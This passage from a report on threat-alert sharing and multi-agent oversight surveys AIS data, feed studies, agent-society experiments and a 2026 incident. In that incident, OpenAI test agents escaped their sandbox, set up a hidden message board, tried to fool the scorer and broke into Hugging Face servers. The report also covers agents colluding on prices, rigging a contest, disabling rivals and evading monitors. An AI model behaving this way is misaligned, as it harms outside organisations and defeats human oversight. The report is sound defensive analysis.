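| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The volume of indicators shared through AIS depended heavily on individual suppliers. It collapsed in 2022 after a federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators left the program. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* attributes the departure to unspecified security concerns. Volume recovered in 2024 because a private security platform joined and passed on indicators from its own customers. The platform supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. Without it, that collection would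 have held about 545,000 indicators, barely more than the 514,000 of the year before. The headline total is also inflated because it sums AIS's separate collections, and the platform put more than 4 million indicators into each of the two largest.

Participation in CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) service fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. A 2016 White House memorandum had told federal agencies to take part, but this did not keep them connected. The count leaves out some users, because some agencies receive AIS data through another CISA service and some participants are sharing centres that have their own members.

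None of these figures measures how many attacks AIS stopped. The participants the inspector general interviewed called it useful and effective, but only 10 of the 135 organisations asked for feedback gave any, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. CISA did weigh results against costs for a smaller service that shared classified indicators with infrastructure companies. CISA distributed 2,315 of these indicators in 2023, then stopped because the technology and staff cost more than the successes justified.

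The quality of shared indicators has been a complaint for years. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving it, and MeriTalk's *CISA Must Improve Cyber Threat Data Sharing, DHS OIG Says* describes indicators that arrived with too little context for recipients to act on. CISA explained in *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* that it had put speed first in the early years but that users now valued context and precision more than volume. It has been planning a new platform since 2024. In September 2025 it had no near-term plan to close AIS, but the law that protects companies from liability for sharing has since relied on short extensions. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

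### How much feeds cover, and how quickly

Studies of commercial and public threat feeds have found that each feed covers only a small part of the threats. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) measured large differences in accuracy and coverage between feeds. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) found that expensive commercial feeds had little in common. When an indicator did appear in two vendors' feeds, it reached the second a month after the first, on average. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) puts the overlap in the 2020 study at 2.5% to 4.0% and notes that later work confirmed how much feeds differ.

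Feeds may overlap little because the vendors watch different attackers, in which case buying several feeds is sensible, or because each vendor misses most of what the same attackers do. Two independent alerts are much stronger evidence than one, but in either case a recipient will seldom get the second, because most indicators will appear in only one feed.

Jin and colleagues collected about 6 million STIX objects that ten public sources had shared between 2014 and 2023. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90% of them. About 72% of the web addresses appeared no later than the day they reached VirusTotal, a widely used service that checks files and addresses with many security products. Malware signatures were much slower to appear, which is a serious weakness because, by one estimate the researchers cite, 54% of malware samples are active for only 24 hours.

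*TIBlender* (2026) compares public threat feeds with a system that extracts indicators from social media posts. Over 31 days, each of six feeds lacked at least 83% of the indicators the system found. Some of those indicators may have been wrong, so their absence doesn't prove that the feeds missed real threats. Of the 1,126 indicators that appeared both on social media and in the feeds, 18.7% appeared on social media first.

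Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) tracked individual alerts in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*. They created harmless programs that behaved suspiciously, like software that records keystrokes, and submitted a different one to each of 30 security vendors. Whenever a program ran, it contacted a web address containing a unique marker, so the researchers could tell which copy had reached which company.

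Two-thirds of the vendors analysed the program, almost always within 30 minutes, but only 17% shared what they learned. Four companies acted as hubs that collected and redistributed most of the information. One antivirus vendor seems to have waited about two days before passing its program to a hub, and many other companies analysed it soon afterwards. Galloway and colleagues estimate that such delays lengthened the time to block or suspend an address by up to 20%. Services that block dangerous sites for their users often acted within a day of receiving the information. Registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, took 8 to 11 days to suspend an address.

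This study is a better measure of how an alert travels than any count of indicators. But it covers only vendors with open submission pages, and private exchanges between trusted partners may work faster.

### Sector centres and the EU's cyber hubs

Banks and water companies face different attacks, so many industries have their own Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), membership groups that exchange alerts privately. Smaller groups can share more sensitive material and leave out what their members don't need. AI developers have a comparable channel through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

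The AIS review gives indirect evidence that organisations want this. Participants told CISA that they were less troubled by the number of indicators than by the difficulty of sorting them by sector. Some of their security devices can hold only a limited number of indicators, so a hospital that fills one with threats to factories has less room for threats to hospitals. AIS has no sector-specific collections, and some organisations avoid uncategorised indicators altogether.

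Some US agencies have built their own services for specific sectors. The joint inspectors general's review describes an energy programme that gathers indicators from devices at the edges of companies' networks, and a Treasury feed, launched in May 2024, that combines sources chosen for financial firms. The review does not establish whether members of these services suffer fewer break-ins. Swift's fraud-detection trial with 13 banks is stronger evidence because it measured detection, though it involved sharing transaction patterns rather than ordinary threat alerts.

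The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, lets governments set up national cyber hubs, and three or more countries can combine theirs into a cross-border hub. Members sign an agreement on what they will share and under what conditions. A national hub that accepts EU funding must join a cross-border hub within two years or lose access to further support under the scheme. If a cross-border hub learns of a possible large-scale incident, it must inform EU and national authorities without undue delay. The hubs are too new to have shown whether this improves defence. Tying funding to membership guards against a decline like the one in AIS, but a country could join and still contribute very little.

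### Free riders and missing context

Many members take alerts without giving any. In Galloway and colleagues' experiment, antivirus companies generally received more than they passed on. The US Commerce Department mostly shared with other agencies only when it had to report an incident. According to CISA officials, some federal bodies were reluctant to spend resources on preparing alerts for outsiders, and others thought they weren't yet advanced enough to produce anything new of value. Commercial vendors have a financial reason not to share, since customers pay for indicators that competitors don't have.

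A quota can make members contribute, but it rewards volume. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) tested a way to score contributors by the quality of their indicators, using antivirus vendors' labels for malware samples. The score reflected whether a label was correct, how relevant the threat was and how useful the label would be. Several vendors that had contributed a great deal scored close to zero. A group can therefore identify members whose contributions look better than they are, though the test doesn't show that publishing the scores would make those members improve. The ranking also depends on whose threats count as relevant.

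Adding context takes more work than adding indicators. Jin and colleagues found that only 0.09% of STIX indicators included a rule that could detect the attack automatically, although the format has a place for one. More than half described the threat in ordinary prose, which an analyst has to read. About 19% of the entries about attackers contained incorrect information. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) examined 1,853 public collections of rules for recognising malicious files and found that the vast majority of their 8.4 million rules were duplicates.

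CISA now attaches an opinion score to every AIS indicator so that recipients can filter out doubtful ones. This is a sensible way to save analysts' time, and the 14 security professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed would probably welcome it, since they cared more about saving time than about complete coverage. But the inspector general's review describes the score's purpose without measuring its effect on false alarms. A fair test would compare how often high-scored and low-scored indicators were right.

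### False alerts, copies and corrections

Galloway and colleagues' programs were harmless, so the experiment also shows how far a false alert can spread. On average, more than 27 security products on VirusTotal flagged each program, and blocking services and registrars cut off some of the addresses the programs had contacted. Because the researchers had designed the programs to look malicious, the results are a poor measure of everyday accuracy.

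In another test, they wrapped a copy of WinRAR, a popular file-compression program, in a layer of encryption and compression and added a harmless signal to show when someone ran it. Between 31 and 40 of VirusTotal's 72 antivirus products flagged the result, apparently because the wrapping looked suspicious. At the upper end of that range, a majority vote would have labeled a legitimate program malicious.

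Such agreement is harder to interpret because vendors often copy each other's verdicts, which Galloway and colleagues warn can create an "illusion of consensus". When one company analyses a file and another analyses a second file that came from it, the link between the two is also often lost. The researchers recommend that vendors record where their evidence came from. STIX already has fields for some of this information.

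An attacker can also poison a feed with false entries, for example to get a competitor's site blocked. Galloway and colleagues cite studies in which researchers manipulated automatic domain-blocking systems. Training those systems on manipulated examples, one of the few remedies that researchers have tested, protected them against some of the attacks. As a simpler defence, MISP includes lists of well-known harmless addresses and can warn a user whose alert contains one. These lists protect a large search engine much better than a small company that isn't on them. Human review also helps, but the registrars still suspended harmless addresses despite their slower process.

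An author who discovers a mistake in a STIX alert can withdraw it by issuing a new version with the same identifier, marked as revoked. The recipient's software then has to download the new version, match the identifier and undo whatever the original alert triggered. If an analyst copied only the address into a firewall, the firewall has no identifier to match and the block can stay indefinitely. An expiry date is a useful backup because it works even if the author never notices the mistake, but it also ends the protection if a real threat lasts longer than expected.

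Researchers have measured the spread of alerts much more closely than the spread of withdrawals of alerts. The study of detection rules found that copied collections took up new rules slowly and behaved more like archives than live feeds, so corrections would probably reach them just as slowly. Anyone wrongly listed through AIS also cannot identify the original sender and would have to go through CISA.

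The wholesaler's bad-payer mark on the dental clinics could have caused the same problem. Even if the wholesaler had withdrawn the mark the next morning, every marketplace that had recorded "refuse this buyer" without the reason would have kept refusing the clinics. A guardrail that acts on an outside alert should therefore store the alert's identifier with the block and, before each new refusal, check whether the alert has been withdrawn.

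### Advice and orders

AIS participants decide which indicators to use, and a company that ignores a correct alert breaks no programme rule. This limits the damage from mistaken alerts, because recipients with different policies won't all block a wrongly listed address at once. It also means that sharing an alert doesn't guarantee that any recipient is protected.

Some arrangements leave the decision to fewer organisations. An organisation can send its web traffic through a protective service that refuses connections to dangerous addresses. It then benefits from each alert without having to evaluate it, but a wrong decision by the service affects every customer. The large carriers that reject invalid routes have much the same influence over the smaller networks that connect through them.

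An authority can also make action compulsory. CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, and a 2021 directive required federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines. The obligation is reasonable partly because CISA lists a flaw only when there is reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. A mistaken listing also does limited harm, mainly unnecessary maintenance for agencies, whereas a mistaken order to block a company could put it out of business.

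Operators of AI agents could therefore base the required response to an alert on how much harm a mistaken response would do. A marketplace might require its members to end a session at once when an identity provider reports stolen credentials, because the real owner can sign in again. For an alert alleging fraud by another company's agent, the marketplace could require members to review the evidence within an hour and record a decision, but let them choose what to do.

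## Controlled experiments: rules and monitors among AI agents

Whether a marketplace should block harmful actions or punish them afterwards depends partly on how AI agents respond to each. Researchers can test this by rerunning a simulation with only one rule changed.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues published the most relevant tests in November 2026. Their simulated town, CoordX World, has ten agents that talk, vote and work for the credits they need to stay alive. Each agent takes a turn every simulated hour and can use 39 tools, four of which are offences: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and setting fire to a building.

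The four studies had 79 main runs in total, and the researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before each study began. Every agent used the same Grok model. Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose Grok as a hard case because a town of ten Grok agents had turned violent and lost all ten agents within four days in Emergence World, the simulation they copied.

### Refusing an offence or punishing it

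The studies compared prevention with deterrence. Under prevention, software checks each signed action before it takes effect and blocks all four offences. Under deterrence, the offence goes ahead, but a victim or witness can report it, and the offender receives a penalty if the report is proven.

In 18 runs with a full ban enforced through the shared record, the software refused all 341 attempted offences. The design guarantees this result as long as the software has no flaws, and the agents had no way to attack it. Not every agent gave up after being refused. One agent, Anchor, made 109 of the 124 attempts in the first two studies. Anchor's profile contained instructions to create conflict, including through physical confrontation.

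Keeping a signed record made no clear difference unless the software also enforced rules. Three runs with signed but unchecked actions had between 3 and 20 offences each, while three runs without signatures had between 0 and 33. The researchers also tried quotas, which allowed a limited number of each offence. The agents never exceeded their quotas, but in one run they used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. A guardrail that covers only the most common offence may therefore shift agents to another.

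Deterrence did much worse at first. In the second study, five runs without enforcement produced 191 offences, compared with 267 in five runs where deterrence relied on witnesses and 260 in five where it relied on the shared record. This barely tested deterrence, though, because agents could file reports only at the police station and few went there. The third study let agents report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of offences. When the shared record supplied the proof, 36 of 39 reports succeeded (92%), compared with 21 of 50 (42%) when proof depended on witnesses.

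The researchers had largely set this gap in advance. The software accepted each genuine witness report with a probability taken from New South Wales police statistics, such as 49% for intimidation and 21% for theft. It accepted every report based on the shared record that matched a logged offence, and the three that failed matched none. The study can therefore test what agents do when proof is nearly certain, but not how reliable witnesses are.

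Agents committed fewer offences when proof was nearly certain, 118 compared with 154. The prompt may account for some of the difference, because one group of agents read that a reported crime is always proven and the other only that it may be. Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the reduction to the nine agents other than Anchor, who went from 28 offences to 11, but their totals imply that Anchor's offences also fell, from 126 to 107. Chance could explain either change, since runs under identical rules ranged from 2 offences to 123 in one condition of the second study.

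Penalties had no visible effect on the agents that received them. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next offence was one simulated hour. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties, so this result mostly reflects one agent's behaviour. Offenders also gained more influence, a score that sets wages, than they could expect to lose. By the researchers' estimate, an offender gained 80 points from an intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. At the actual reporting rate, the expected loss was about 69 points if proof was certain and 34 if it depended on witnesses. On these figures, agents would have had to report at least 38% of intimidations to offset the gain under certain proof, and 78% under witness proof. Reporting was also risky, as offenders committed 32 offences against agents that had reported them.

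A marketplace experiment also favours prevention. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 agents bartered three perishable goods over 200 rounds. In any trade, an agent could take the other side's goods without delivering its own. The researchers added 16 agents that always cheated, in three waves, bringing the total to 34. They ran the market once with messages alone and once with each of seven added rules. The last column of the table gives the average benefit to an honest agent in each round, added up over the run.

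| Rule | How it works | Honest agents' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Carries out both sides of a trade if both agents choose to use it | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents cut links to cheats and request new partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Software issues warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Messages only | Agents can warn one another but have no other protection | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays a penalty | 1,130 |
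| Reputation | Everyone can see each agent's record as a score | 1,105 |
| Court | A victim pays a fee to file a complaint | 852 |
| Private sanctions | An agent pays to inflict a loss on another | 685 |

The two rules that made agents pay to enforce them did worse than having no rule. Fees discouraged victims from complaining, and agents waited for others to pay for sanctions. The regulator also acted after the offence, but it imposed penalties automatically and did slightly better than messages alone. Punishment may therefore help when it doesn't depend on agents volunteering to impose it.

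The exact ranking is weak evidence because Ng and Shen ran each rule only once. They later tested the mediator against six kinds of saboteur. The most damaging kind reduced honest agents' benefit by 13%, but the first kind increased it by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the first kind gave the other agents more opportunities to trade, though a change of that size could also be due to chance.

### Who runs the check

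A mediator protects both sides only if it is honest, as the software was in the first three CoordX studies. In the fourth, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one of them cheat. Organisations A and B had three agents each, and C had four, including Anchor.

The study compared a central host with a shared record. With the central host, organisation C ran the software that blocked offences, kept the only log and judged every report. With the shared record, each organisation ran its own check, and an agent's action took effect only if every organisation other than the agent's own accepted it. Proof of an offence also had to come from outside the accused agent's organisation. When C cheated, it let its own agents offend, deleted their offences from its log and filed false reports against agents of A and B. The study ran each arrangement five times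 with C honest and five times with C cheating.

| Arrangement | Offences that took effect | Attempts refused | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

The honest central host worked as well as the shared record, so operators with a marketplace they can trust may not need anything more elaborate. When the host cheated, it upheld none of the 42 complaints against its own agents. Fifteen of the complaints came from C's agents, which were also Anchor's victims. The shared record prevented both the offences and the false convictions in all ten of its runs. Because these outcomes follow from the design, Hyland-Wood and colleagues had listed them in advance as checks that the simulation worked.

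When the host cheated, agents of A and B filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and no agent proposed expelling any of C's agents. The researchers had expected agents of A and B to stop filing useless reports or to strike back, though they were less sure of this prediction. An operator therefore can't rely on its agents to work around a dishonest platform and would have to compare the platform's decisions with its own records.

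The study didn't test one obvious form of cheating. Every other organisation had to accept an action, so C could have blocked legitimate actions by A and B (the veto problem of deny-overrides), but the researchers' script had C apply the rules to the others honestly. The studies also didn't measure how much useful work was lost. Nor did they measure how far agents misled one another or conspired through permitted messages, which the checks can't detect. The researchers had a stake in the protocol, though they published the data from every run.

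### Watching a group

Monitors can look for misleading messages and conspiracies, but a group of agents can misbehave even if each member seems acceptable alone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared groups of agents with single agents built on the same model, using 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with guidelines for safe behaviour. Across five models, the groups achieved more of the business goals but followed the guidelines less closely.

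The cause can be as simple as missing context. In an example from *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), a research agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the "Titan module". A marketing agent reads the log and emails customers about the fix. If Titan is confidential, the two agents have together leaked a secret, even though the log entry was proper and companies usually like to announce bug fixes. To catch the leak, a monitor would need to know both that Titan is confidential and that the email mentions it.

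A supervisor that can see the whole group of agents can limit the damage malicious ones do. *Among Us* (2026) put malicious models into systems in which several language models work together, which lowered performance by about 7% on reasoning tests and 8% on safety tests. Outside supervisors that could disable suspect models brought performance back to about 95% of its original level on average. The systems had kept most of their performance without a supervisor, so the supervisors account for only a small part of that 95%.

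In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2026), agents managed a shared resource. Groups of cooperative agents always lasted the full 12 rounds, but any kind of uncooperative behaviour could cause a group to collapse within one to seven rounds. Monitors built on language models detected some of these behaviours but largely missed others.

With so little time to react, a monitor may need to step in before an agent acts, as Barbi, Yoran and Geva propose in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*. They give the example of a game in which each agent knows part of the answer and any agent can end the game with a guess, so one overconfident agent can make the whole group fail.

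Close inspection of every action would be slow and expensive. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an experiment by Kutasov and colleagues in which software made an agent redo suspicious actions and passed critical ones to a more trusted model. Measured safety rose from 50% to 96%, and the rule for critical actions held up best against well-informed attackers. An operator with a limited inspection budget could therefore start with the actions that would do the most damage, such as large payments, whether or not they look suspicious.

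A monitor that covers several operators would have less data. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) maps which agents receive which other agents' output, and uses the map to model how a false statement spreads. One company can draw this map from its own message logs, but separate operators would first have to pool theirs.

### Ideas that spread between agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to adopt them and then spread them to other agents. In one test, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a cause to promote, such as the welfare of whales or the supremacy of AI. After 30 turns, the researchers checked whether the other five were advocating the cause in their own notes.

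Harmless causes spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could contact only one colleague, because they often got no further than that colleague.

The second test was more like a meeting between strangers. Two agents exchanged messages briefly, then forgot everything about the meeting except what they had saved in files. Agents that had picked up the idea then met new agents. If an agent passes on an idea with probability p at each meeting, the idea tends to spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/p others.

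For ideas that told agents to take an action, p depended heavily on where the agent had saved them. Agents passed on an idea in 55% of meetings if it was in the file that holds their standing instructions, so two meetings per agent would be enough for exponential spread. If it was in another file, they passed it on in only 17% of meetings, and each agent would need about six. Operators could probably slow such ideas considerably by preventing agents from rewriting their own standing instructions.

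The most effective protection was a short warning about ideas that spread themselves, placed in an agent's instructions. It stopped transmission entirely in the second test, even after the researchers tried to adapt their messages to it. Some agents with the warning persuaded the sender to remove the idea from its files. Agents busy with a task spread ideas less than idle agents did. Agents were also more suspicious if they believed they were on a social network.

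Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a small copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents. Ideas alone failed to spread there, but one that they combined with conventional malware spread moderately well. They found no evidence of very successful spread on the real Moltbook either. Anderson suggests that the modest results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread in real groups.

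*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a belief was harder to remove from a population of agents once established than to keep out, so early protection is worthwhile. Sellers who refuse the dental clinics because other sellers do would be similarly hard to correct. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents that never contact one another directly can still pick up harmful behaviour from a shared resource. It recommends auditing these resources as well as making the agents more resistant.

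Reminding an agent of its instructions can do harm. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3,500 three-player games of cooperation and betrayal, and gave the models personality questionnaires before and after. Two of the four models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2, generally became more antisocial, especially if an opponent had malicious instructions. Llama's agreeableness score fell by 32 percentage points after games with such an opponent. The drop was 46 points when the researchers repeated the agent's original instructions at every turn, but only 6 when they also restated values the model had endorsed before the game, such as kindness.

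The original instructions began "You are a competitive game player", which may be why repeating them backfired. A reminder probably needs to name the danger or the value that matters. The scores come from yes-or-no questions, so they may not predict what the models would do in a real negotiation.

### Weighing other agents' reports

Shared alerts help only if the recipient gives them the right weight. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two tests of this ability. In one, an agent made choices, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a careful agent could identify the liar from contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models'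 accuracy fell to about 62%.

The other test rewarded agents for listening to a single member of their group. Groups of four had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and only individual members knew the decisive facts. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

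Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would help in the first test and hurt in the second. If only one monitor has evidence of fraud, it is in the same position as the group member with the decisive fact. The recipient should therefore judge its alert by the evidence and where that evidence came from, rather than by how many others agree.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) found that agreement among agents can be misleading. It studied a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted messages, traded and voted on one another's contributions. The researchers had one agent post a false accusation against another. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. An agent that called the discussion a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

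In another of the Microsoft tests, a harmful message passed through all six agents in the test group and collected private data from each. It kept circulating for more than 12 minutes and stopped only when the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take, after the data had already leaked. Microsoft Research also saw a small fraction of agents adopt security habits that limited how far attacks spread.

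### Agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also come into conflict without any false messages or bad intentions. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one Python program and told each to convert it to a different language. It ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours at a time. The agents didn't know about one another at first, but they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began stopping one another's programs and disabling one another's accounts.

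Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had locked the others out first. Capability alone doesn't explain the truces, since Anthropic observed that more capable models could also take forceful action faster.

A truce could create a problem if the agents worked for different companies. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to find the fastest language, and in one of them the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two abandoned their instructions. Had they worked for different companies, those two would have given up their owners' interests without asking, after a contest that the third had tried to bias. An operator could avoid this by requiring its agent to consult a person before conceding.

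The use of force is probably less relevant to dealings between companies, because these agents had administrator rights on a shared machine, which one company would rarely give to another's agent. Still, an agent with ordinary access could cancel orders or flood a service with requests.

Flooding can also happen without hostility, because agents built on the same model often react in the same way. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and each tried to secure a place by checking the queue up to 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. A limit at the shared system would contain such flooding more reliably than limits that each operator sets.

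Better coordination also has risks. When Anthropic gave competing sellers' agents a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, they kept matching one another's prices using only the public listings. A marketplace that helps agents avoid conflict would therefore also have to watch for agreements at customers' expense.

### Who operated the agents

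In all of these experiments, one organisation could set the rules for every agent, so they had singular governance by the test that Reid and colleagues use. None involved agents that separate organisations built and controlled independently. The experiments reproduced parts of the separation between operators, and the table shows which parts for the experiments that came closest.

| Experiment | What was separate | Who was in control |
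|---|---|---|
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues, fourth study | Three simulated organisations, each with its own check on actions | One research team |
| Ng and Shen | Each agent's interests and private messages | One research team |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, second test | Each agent's files and closed-off computing environment | One research team |
| Anthropic, shared program | Each agent's instructions and computer | One company |
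| Microsoft Research | The person each agent acted for, and its instructions and memory | One company |

The Microsoft platform is the most realistic of these, because its agents served different people and had built up weeks of history. In another live test, *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and file systems. The agents sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners. In Anthropic's Project Deal, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite, Claude agents bought and sold real goods for 69 employees and closed 186 deals. Employees with weaker models didn't notice that they got worse terms than those with stronger ones.

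These agents all served different people, but no company had to keep secrets from another, accept a competitor's rules or persuade a competitor to hand over its logs. Having to do these things could make coordination harder than it was in the experiments. But agents from different companies would probably be less alike than copies of one model, which might prevent some of the mass reactions that Anthropic saw.

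The results for refusing actions should transfer best to systems run by separate operators, because a refusal works whatever model the agent uses. Figures such as the 98% of runs that ended in a truce depend on the model and setting, so they may not transfer at all. In its call for research proposals, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, the Cooperative AI Foundation is still seeking oversight methods that work when agents have several owners and each overseer sees only part of the system.

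## Case reports: AI agent incidents that involved outside organisations

In 2026, agents under test at one organisation repeatedly acted against other organisations' systems. Most of the known facts come from the organisations involved, which held the logs and had reputations to protect. Nobody can rerun the incidents with better coordination, so we can only infer what a shared alert, a common stop rule or joined logs would have changed.

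### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack so that it can choose suitable safeguards. In July 2026, agents taking one of these tests, ExploitGym, escaped their closed-off environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

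OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these tasks did most of the cheating. OpenAI (2026) first explained the breach as an attempt to steal the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be looking more for ways to fool the automated scorer than for the answers.

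OpenAI ran these tests without two kinds of guardrail. It had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with dangerous hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI has used the incident to improve how well its monitoring recognises this kind of behaviour.

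OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but in May an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the agents shared, asking for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board. OpenAI staff noticed parts of the problem several times before anyone connected them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
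| Late May | Agents use the board and reach the internet without permission | One OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and the board, and advise that the test can continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5 July | After the store crashes, responders discover that agents had taken administrator control of it | The leaders of OpenAI's response, who don't know about the board |
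| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, though nobody has identified whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data | Neither company knows of OpenAI's role |
| 19 July | A monitor raises an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own network | OpenAI, which does not yet connect this with Hugging Face |
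| 20 July | The companies compare stolen credentials and find the connection | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

OpenAI's repair on 5 July removed the message board by accident. Responders saved the old storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store, which came back without the messages. The next day they reported a flaw in Artifactory to its maker, JFrog, so at least one warning reached another organisation quickly. But the leaders of the response had not recognised the board or its importance, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July the agents had built a new board.

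Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some refused, and OpenAI quotes a few that called the activity unethical. It also reports that some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Anderson, writing on the day OpenAI published its findings, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report the group. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on agents to report one another.

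The outside investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they said they had marked every important removal. The scope of their investigation excluded OpenAI's detection and response, so the first three rows of the table rely on OpenAI's statements.

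### How the warning reached OpenAI

Hugging Face detected the breach with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real threats from routine noise in security signals. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and told law enforcement. It knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but not which model the system used.

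Hugging Face's investigators then asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack records, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. Arranging such access beforehand would probably have saved time, though a provider would still have to keep attackers from obtaining it.

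The two companies found the connection partly by luck. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled and learned that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in on its systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence of events, based on a talk by OpenAI. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the account where the agents had stored the files.

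The agents had also used accounts on four other services, including one to relay traffic and another to store data. On 28 July, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that the cloud company Modal Labs had confirmed the agents broke into a customer's application. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. Each of these organisations could have observed only a small part of the attack.

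### What might have stopped it

A stop rule within OpenAI would probably have made the most difference. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, staff confirmed that the suspicious activity was real but let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the June alert had counted as severe, that rule would have stopped the test. But stopping alone is not enough, because OpenAI had interrupted its hacking tests after the crash and restarted them two days later. Staff would also have needed to explain how the agents were cooperating before restarting the tests.

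Better sharing of alerts within OpenAI might have supplied that explanation. One team had seen the message board in late May and on-call staff had traced it in June, but the people leading the July response didn't know about it. The most important communication gap was between teams at OpenAI, and closing it didn't require an agreement with another company.

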